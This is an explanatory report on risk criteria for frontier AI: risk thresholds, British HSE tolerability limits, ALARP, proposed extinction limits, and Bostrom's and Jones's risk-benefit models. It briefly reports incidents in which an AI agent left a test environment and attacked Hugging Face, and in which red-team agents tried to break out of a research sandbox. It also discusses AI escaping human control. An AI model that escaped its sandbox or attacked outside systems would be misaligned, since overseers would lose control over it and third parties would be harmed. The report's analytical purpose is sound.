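# When is developing powerful AI too risky? Risk-benefit criteria, precaution and warnings against overconfidence

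## What is being decided, and the terms used

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write, program and answer expert questions, and they increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Several times in a model's life, the company has to judge whether the next step is too dangerous, and governments have begun to set some of the conditions for taking it. The judgement is hard partly because the same ability often makes a model both useful and dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. The paper also raises concerns about attacks on critical infrastructure and, more speculatively, systems that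 evade human control and do large-scale harm on their own.

The definition of frontier AI is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as AI that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests, and includes systems as well as models. A model is the trained network. A system is the model together with the tools, permissions and safeguards around it, so the same model can be fairly harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

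### The decisions, and two ways to get them wrong

Koessler and colleagues write that much of the risk could stem from a few "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to begin the last big training run or put a finished model into use. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes three stages that a model goes through. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the outside. In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. If the company pauses along the way, it must also decide when to resume.

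OpenAI faced all of these decisions within a few months of 2026. On August 7 it said that it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, as Fiegerman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. Eleven days later it was delaying the start of its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend), as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later held back the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On October 1 it resumed frontier training after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day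 pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of its own AI agents tried to break out of the research environment, and the company repaired the weaknesses they found.

Steps before release can also be dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A rule that applied only to release would not have covered that test. The decision is often "not yet" or "not without better monitoring" rather than a plain yes or no, and a company that gets a bad result can add safeguards and assess the risk again.

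Each decision-maker can err by allowing something that proves harmful or by blocking something that would have proved beneficial. These mistakes correspond to what statisticians call type II errors (missing a real effect) and type I errors (reporting an effect that is not there). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates the two with an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Flying with a bad engine is so much worse than delaying a flight with a good one that hardly anyone objects to the false alarm. Science ordinarily puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. A researcher who claims a new effect has to prove it, and the usual standards of statistical significance protect against false alarms but not against missed effects. According to the entry, the right standard of evidence for a textbook is unlikely to also be the right one for protecting people, so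 a suspicion too weak to count as established science may still justify a protective measure.

The engine case is easy because delaying a flight does little harm. Delaying an AI model could mean losing major benefits if it would have sped up medical research, or almost none if people would mostly have used it to write advertisements. Whoever blocks the model may never find out which. Caution becomes excessive when the last precaution added does more harm than it prevents, counting lost benefits as harm and judging by the criterion in use. This definition doesn't settle which criterion to use, or whether caution can be excessive under every criterion.

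The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence and what happens if nobody can. A developer can carry it by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Who carries the burden matters when evidence is incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in 2026. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes. A developer that must prove safety would still have to show that such fixes work, but it might not have to if objectors must prove danger.

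### Risk, expected value and uncertainty

This report uses "risk" to mean the likelihood and severity of a harm, taken together, and treats benefits separately. Everyday speech and some technical writing use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five established meanings, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, and its probability alone. Some recent standards also count good outcomes as part of risk.

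The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability of the harm × its severity

One sense of "risk" is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that kills 500 people has an expected toll of 5 deaths. An American study of nuclear reactor safety introduced this sense into risk analysis in 1975, and some analysts now accept no other. Expected benefit is calculated in the same way.

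Multiplying probability by deaths loses information. A one-in-a-million chance of killing five million people also has an expected toll of 5, but few people would regard it as the same risk as the accident above. Regulators therefore often keep the two numbers separate. They can plot the number of deaths on one axis of a chart and, on the other, how often per year an accident kills at least that many people. A limit is then a line on the chart, and regulators can make it stricter for rare disasters than multiplication alone would suggest.

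All of this assumes a probability. Decision theorists speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are available, "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known, and sometimes "under ignorance" when there is no information about them at all. Economists also speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. In *From the casino to the jungle*, Hansson compares decisions under risk to playing roulette and decisions under uncertainty to an expedition into a jungle that may hold unknown dangers. He argues that life is mostly like the jungle, but that the disciplines that advise decision-makers commonly proceed as if they were in the casino.

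Almost no odds outside a casino are known for certain, but some estimates can safely be treated as known. An engineer can do this with the failure rate of a component after long, well-documented use, but not with experts' guesses about a new type of component. A new frontier model looks much more like the new component. People can still put a number on the chance that it causes a catastrophe, but that number is based on judgement rather than a long record of failures.

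*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. If a rival already offers a model that is equally good at helping criminals, a second such model adds little risk, even if the total risk is high. That conclusion depends on using the rival's model as the baseline, and developers do not agree on which baseline to use.

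### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Developers and regulators try to settle part of the decision in advance by setting thresholds, values above which extra safety measures become necessary or work has to stop. The three most important kinds are based on the computing power used in training, what the model can do, and the risk it poses. Koessler and colleagues treat computing power as a rough indicator of what a model can do, and what it can do as a rough indicator of the risk. Each quantity is closer than the last to what people care about, but harder to measure.

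A compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gives this figure as current. A model above the threshold is still legal, but its provider has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, and that outsiders may be able to check it. The same report warns against using compute alone, because a threshold soon becomes outdated as training methods grow more efficient, and because compute takes no account of how people distribute and use a model. The European Commission can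 address the first problem by updating the figure without sending it through the full parliament, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes the definition in full. Testers can at least try to check whether a model has these capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body,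 reports that developers use this kind of threshold more than any other.

The definition of "Critical" doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to get hurt. That likelihood also depends on who can access the model, what they want and how well their targets can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be too strict, because the people who would misuse the ability may never get access to it.

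A risk threshold states directly how likely a harm of a given severity is allowed to be. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold under which a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals using it to cause a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points, but they don't specify either number. A risk threshold needs a likelihood as well as a severity. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives it only partial credit for this definition because the company has not said how much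 risk of such harm it would accept.

These terms have no settled usage, and the original documents sometimes switch them. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what are defined above as capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions published by the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), cautions that no universally accepted definitions exist.

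### Four ways of deciding

The choice of a threshold still has to be justified, and some decisions have to be made without a threshold. There are four competing positions on how to reason about these choices. A fixed limit on risk forbids any step whose estimated risk exceeds a level set in advance, and benefits can count only in choosing that level. A risk-benefit criterion allows a step when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. A precautionary principle calls for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proven it. An overconfidence warning is the claim that decision-makers trust their own knowledge or control more than they should. Its proponents often call this hubris.

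People who agree on the facts can still disagree about when to regulate AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the duty to regulate AI, describes critics who weigh costs against benefits and would postpone regulation aimed at a distant and unlikely threat until regulators know more. Under a precautionary principle, that lack of knowledge does not justify waiting. The paper adds that precaution in international law does consider cost-effectiveness, which is narrower than weighing costs against benefits. Cost-effectiveness concerns how to get a given amount of protection at the lowest cost, not whether that protection is worth the cost.

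### An invented example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A developer has finished a model that would save 1,000 lives a year, perhaps through better medical diagnosis, for the two years before a better model replaces it. The developer also puts the chance that release causes a catastrophe killing one million people at 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic is short:

- lives saved: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000
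- expected deaths: 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

The word "expected" can mislead here, because 1,000 deaths is not one of the possible outcomes. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe does not happen and 2,000 lives are saved, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a million people die. (A catastrophe might also cut off the medical benefits, but that would lower the expected number of lives saved by at most 2.) A developer who releases the model will therefore almost certainly look right afterwards, even if the decision was unwise, while a developer who withholds it will be unable to show that doing so prevented a disaster.

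The two totals also rest on different kinds of evidence. The number of lives saved is close to a forecast about a known use, while the 1 in 1,000 is the developer's own judgement about an event that has never happened, and the developer stands to gain from release. The sums count every life equally, although the patients who benefit and the people who would die in a catastrophe need not be the same people, and nobody has asked the second group whether they accept the risk. Both figures describe what this model adds to a world without it, so the example assumes for now that no rival is about to release something similar. It also assumes there is no background hazard, which is the yearly chance that the same loss occurs anyway while one waits.

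## Fixed limits on acceptable risk

The developer in the invented example does its calculations after it has finished the model. By then it has paid for the training, and it earns nothing back until it releases the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they estimated is acceptable. A company that has already set the largest risk it will accept can't do this as easily. It also can't commission a risk estimate and then ignore it, because the estimate either falls under the limit or exceeds it.

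A limit also protects people who have no say in the decision. A climber on a dangerous route accepts the risk for the sake of the climb, while someone killed because a criminal misused an AI model may have gained nothing from the model. According to *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, people demand that the risks others impose on them be far lower than the risks they choose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar complaint about AI in Fortune (2026), where he describes human civilisation as possible "collateral damage" of the race to build it. If a decision-maker only compares total benefits with total risks, a large enough gain for some people can justify almost any risk to others, whereas a fixed limit protects those others however large the gain.

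Companies that release models accept some level of risk whether or not they state it. If they state it as a number, outsiders can dispute it. A company that measures cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can also hold both to the same standard. It can then choose the cheapest safeguards that keep risk under the limit, so regulators don't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be outdated.

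### How aviation and nuclear regulators do it

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) convert the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours to one per 114,155 plane-years, counting every hour of the year as flight. At that limit, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would still have one such failure about every 27 years on average. Engineers estimate such small probabilities with event trees, which follow a fault forward through its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it.

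British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The scheme goes back to Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor and recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. In its reply, HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk live with it for some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it further when they can, whereas people who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

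Within the band, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The leading court case, Edwards v. The National Coal Board, concerned the roof and sides of a road in a mine. According to HSE guidance, the Court of Appeal held that one has to weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. Because the disproportion must be gross, an operator may have to install a safeguard that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, which would be too cautious if costs and benefits counted equally.

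The British scheme therefore sets a point beyond which caution is excessive, but only for risks below the upper limit. Between the two limits, the operator can stop reducing risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Below 1 in a million, HSE considers it unreasonable to demand further improvements that cost money, provided the existing precautions stay in place. Above 1 in 10,000, the operator must reduce the risk or close the plant, however much good the plant does. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues find ALARP vague and blame it for harmful risk aversion and lost innovation. HSE nevertheless extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, and most respondents to its consultation approved.

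### Where the numbers come from

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from the risks that people already live with. He counted about four deaths a year for every conventional power station of a million kilowatts. If society has in effect balanced those deaths against the electricity, the figure can serve as a benchmark for a nuclear station of the same size. Economists call this kind of evidence "revealed preferences". Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, contrast it with surveys, in which researchers ask people directly about their attitudes.

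A weakness of Starr's inference is that people may have put up with a death toll from power stations that they wouldn't have agreed to if asked, perhaps because they didn't know about it or had no alternative. For frontier AI, there is also no long record of deaths to start from.

HSE reasoned in much the same way. It found that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. For the public, HSE divided that figure by ten, with little further argument, and noted that the result matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

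| Yearly risk of death | Use in HSE's scheme | HSE's reason or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The riskier jobs in mining, construction and offshore oil |
| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for a member of the public, from any one large plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Broadly achievable in a new station |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

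The 1 in 100,000 benchmark came from Michael Barnes, who ran a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point. HSE declined to impose his figure on all of industry but adopted it for new nuclear stations, partly because engineers could meet it. The limits therefore reflect both what is feasible and what people will tolerate.

Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many use the same limit for the risk to an individual, 1 in a million a year. They agree far less about accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold range. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the death toll, so the highest acceptable yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for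 one with 1,000.

HSE looked for comparisons here too, and estimated that after safety improvements the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000. HSE thought society might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which it could choose to do without. In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years was just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, because it could not know the risks of future designs and because governments would approve stations one at a time. With a limit for each plant or each AI model, the total risk could keep growing even if every one complied.

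Only a few regulators have set a limit by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Maritime regulators took the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefits, and applied it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit comparison because no other industry offers similar benefits. But revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it possible.

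### From a limit to a decision about a model

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can compare its risk estimate with the threshold directly, or use the threshold to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards. They give more weight to the second use, because testers can measure capabilities more reliably than anyone can estimate risk.

The company first sets the threshold by specifying the harm, the period, the places and the kinds of cause that count. A narrower scope calls for a stricter number. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A twelve-month period would suit a company's business year but could miss a biological weapon that takes several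 years to develop. Where AI adds to an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Next, the company models how the system's capabilities could lead to the harm. For a biological attack, it could ask different experts about different stages, from the initial idea to obtaining, producing and releasing the agent. The company then sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would pass the limit, and attaches safeguards that should bring the estimate back down.

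Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company allows its model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. Its experts expect ten groups a year to seek the model's help. They think that a model with a certain laboratory skill would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000:

- added risk without safeguards: 10 × 4/100,000 = 4 in 10,000
- added risk if safeguards stop nine of the ten groups from getting help: 1 × 4/100,000 = 0.4 in 10,000

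The laboratory skill is therefore a capability threshold, and developers may go ahead with a model that has it only if their safeguards are about that good. If the experts had expected 100 groups, the same safeguards would not have been enough.

Campos and colleagues turn this reasoning into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, often a model's score on a test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get around them. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, requires a certain level of information security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. The tolerated risk and the test score together determine the required level of control. A developer that can't reach that level must pause development.

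Campos and colleagues also describe the tolerated risk as a budget. A developer could allocate more of it to coding ability and less to biology, for example. But they note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. A developer that can't improve its safeguards can only stay within budget by limiting what the model can do. They also admit that it is hard, with current methods, to link a test score to a quantity of risk, and their scheme depends heavily on that link. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades developers by this scheme, including on whether they justify each pair of thresholds with a risk model.

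Weak risk estimates are also the main objection that Koessler and colleagues raise against their own proposal. They also note that a company that can no longer adjust the acceptable risk can still be tempted to understate its risk estimate, and a low number looks more convincing than a vague assurance. Their remedies include outside assessors and checks by regulators. Some people object that frontier AI developers, like electricity suppliers, can't foresee every use of their product and shouldn't have to answer for it. Koessler and colleagues would respond by focusing on large-scale harm from single events where no other developer stands between the company and the harm. They concede that any limit involves hard judgements about the value of a life or of future generations, but companies already make those judgements implicitly each time they release a model.

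For now, they want the number to inform decisions, not determine them. A company that crosses a limit might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. A company might also keep a capability threshold even after finding that it allows too much risk, because the capability is very beneficial or the estimate looks unreliable.

This is a sensible response to bad estimates, but it defeats part of the limit's purpose. A company that wants to release a model can argue that the estimate is unreliable as easily as it could have argued that the risk was acceptable. The arrangement works better if someone with less to gain decides when to override the estimate. Both papers propose that regulators ultimately set the limit, and Koessler and colleagues expect it to play a stronger role if risk estimates improve. Campos and colleagues are already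 stricter, since they want developers to commit to a limit and halt when they can't meet it.

### Limits proposed for human extinction

Neither paper proposes a numerical limit on the chance of the worst outcome, but Russell does. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from a tolerable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million a year. He argues that an acceptable chance of extinction must then lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform also gives his limit as less than one in 100 million a year. NDTV reports that he has urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

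Russell's starting figure is stricter than the American limit for damage to a reactor's core, which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives as 1 in 10,000 a year. The step from a meltdown to extinction is also a matter of judgement. Russell makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter, although extinction would kill vastly more people and prevent all future generations. His limit is still demanding for any one person, because an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year is a tenth of the risk of dying by lightning and a hundredth of what HSE calls broadly acceptable.

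Russell concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The same article reports much higher guesses of the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm: 10 per cent from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 25 per cent from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These are not yearly rates. A 10 per cent chance spread over a century is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, and spread over a decade it is about ten times higher. Either way, the guesses exceed Russell's limit by so much that their exact size hardly matters, and the dispute is over whether they deserve any weight.

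The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of Engels and Baek, wants AI companies to calculate such a probability for themselves. He and his students call it the "Compton constant" and define it as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The Compton constant is an estimate, so it would work as a limit only if someone also set a maximum acceptable value.

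The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, some scientists on the project considered whether the explosion might set off runaway fusion and ignite the atmosphere. People often tell the story as a precedent for a numerical limit on existential risk, with a figure of three in a million.

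The evidence for that figure is poor. It comes from an article by the writer Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test, based on an interview with Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* draws on the same interview but reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The first figure is a limit set beforehand and the second is an estimate, and they differ by a factor of nine.

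Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the bomb for three years, seems to have thought about the question differently. Time quotes him assuring a Senate committee after the war that igniting the air or the sea was "extremely unlikely". Much later he told Scientific American it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Buck also quotes Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Read literally, that would rule out a test with any chance of ending mankind, yet by his own account Compton approved the test at odds above zero. Scientists took the danger seriously enough to study it, but the episode is weak evidence that the Manhattan Project worked to a numerical limit.

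### The limit applied to the example

Suppose the developer in the example has promised never to take a step with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe. It estimates the chance from releasing the model at 1 in 1,000, ten times its limit. It therefore can't release the model as it is, even though it expects the release to save 2,000 lives and cause 1,000 deaths. It can release the model only if it finds safeguards that cut the chance tenfold, which would also cut the expected deaths to 100.

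The developer's figure of 1 in 10,000 equals HSE's upper limit, but the two measure different risks. HSE's figure is one person's yearly risk of dying, while the developer's is the chance of an event that kills a million people. If those victims could be anyone among 8 billion, the release would expose each person to a risk of 1 in 80 million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. The model would therefore pass a limit on individual risk alone. The Dutch formula, if applied far beyond the scale of ordinary nuclear accidents, would allow an event that kills a million people only at a yearly probability of one in a quadrillion. Whether a limit covers individual or collective risk can matter more than the probability it sets.

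A defender of the limit can accept the loss of 1,000 expected lives because a small error in the estimated risk could wipe out that benefit. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths equal the lives saved, and at any higher chance the release does more harm than good. An error of that size would not be unusual in a guess of this kind. The limit is one-twentieth of the break-even chance, which leaves a margin for such errors. The defender may also care about the catastrophe for reasons beyond the expected number of deaths. If developers made fifty such releases, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, which would kill people who had never agreed to the risk.

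A critic can reply that repetition multiplies the benefits too. Refusing fifty times would avoid 50,000 expected deaths but give up 100,000 saved lives. If the developer's risk estimate is too optimistic, the critic would correct it, or have someone else make it, before comparing it with the benefits. The critic can also object that the patients didn't agree to go without the model either.

The critic also objects that the limit does not depend on how much good a particular model would do. It would forbid a model with a 1 in 9,000 chance of the catastrophe even if the model saved a million lives, and allow one with a 1 in 11,000 chance that only wrote advertisements. The expected deaths are about 111 and 91 respectively. An ALARP duty below the limit might stop the advertising model, because its developer could avoid the risk without giving up much, but it would not permit the life-saving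 one. A defender could propose a looser limit for models with exceptional medical benefits, since regulators may consider benefits when they choose the number. Regulators would then have to estimate those benefits and decide how much extra risk they justify.

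## Weighing risks against benefits

People who favour a risk-benefit criterion for AI think that whether a level of risk is acceptable depends on the benefits. Similarly, an operation with a 1 in 20 chance of killing the patient is a bad idea for someone who wants a different nose but a good one for someone who will otherwise die within months.

They also deny that refusing is automatically the safe choice. If a model would have sped up a cure, withholding the model harms the people who die waiting for it, even though nobody will investigate their deaths.

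### Bostrom's now-or-never model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, applies this reasoning to the question of when to launch superintelligence, roughly AI far more capable than any human. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring that change by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

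His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years or so on average. If the launch fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

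(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of success, 1 − x, exceeds 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, which means the risk of universal death must be below about 97 per cent.

The general form also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

- m<sub>0</sub> is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and m<sub>1</sub> is the same risk after a successful launch.
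- q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of a year of life before and after.

The formula follows from the fact that a person with a constant yearly risk of death m lives another 1/m years on average. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>, and a launch is worth (1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>.

The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on how much life a success would add. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives results for a launch where success raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. The cut-off is then 33.3 per cent if quality of life stays the same, 66.7 per cent if it doubles and 93.3 per cent if it rises tenfold. If success added one year at the same quality, the formula would give a cut-off of about 2.4 per cent.

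One objection to the 97 per cent figure is that the formula gives the same value to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a certainty that 97 per cent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level under the stated assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of humanity may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results match. The paper states that it doesn't recommend any particular policy, but its tables of cut-offs are headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which a reader could easily take literally.

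The simple model also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. He therefore adds risk aversion in later versions, which makes the results more cautious but leaves them broadly the same. Giving less weight to distant years can change the results more. If people discount the future at 3 per cent a year and expect no progress in safety, then in his results it is best to launch at a risk of 20 per cent and never to launch at 50 per cent. By the same arithmetic as before, the cut-off is then about 44 per cent.

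The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that even these versions capture what people want. In *Full speed ahead!*, he imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that they would not say 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, and would find the question absurd. This is a guess, but if he is right, someone who launched AI based on Bostrom's figures would be overriding people's preferences to raise their life expectancy, which Häggström calls paternalism.

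### Economic growth against extinction

Besides longer life, people hope that AI will bring much faster economic growth. The economist Charles Jones began by asking how much extinction risk that growth would justify. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

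To compare consumption with lives, he needs a value for a year of life. For the average American he puts it at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of about $40,000. It is worth using the AI for another year as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate. With a growth rate of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, people should continue until v reaches 10. It starts at 6 and rises as they get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar does less for them. At some point they are rich enough to stop.

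When they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

With γ at 1, v reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about 1 in 3. With γ at 2, people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't use the AI at all with either value of γ, because v is already above the level at which they should stop.

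Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time gamble. Adopting AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. In some versions, success also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also includes a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

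| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, moving from fast growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 per cent, because people's well-being is already approaching its upper limit. Halving the death rate raises it to 29 per cent. A longer life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones notes that it comes "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both change a person's chance of being alive. Bostrom's cut-offs are so high mainly because he assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing, so someone who expects AI to bring only riches has no reason to accept them.

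The choice of γ is partly a matter of judgement. Jones finds values of 1 or below unappealing, because a promise of infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction. Much of the economic literature also uses values above 1. Both points make the two lower rows of the table more credible, but even those rows include acceptable risks of more than 1 in 4 if AI lengthens life enough.

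Jones's models treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that his models leave this out and that it could justify lower cut-offs.

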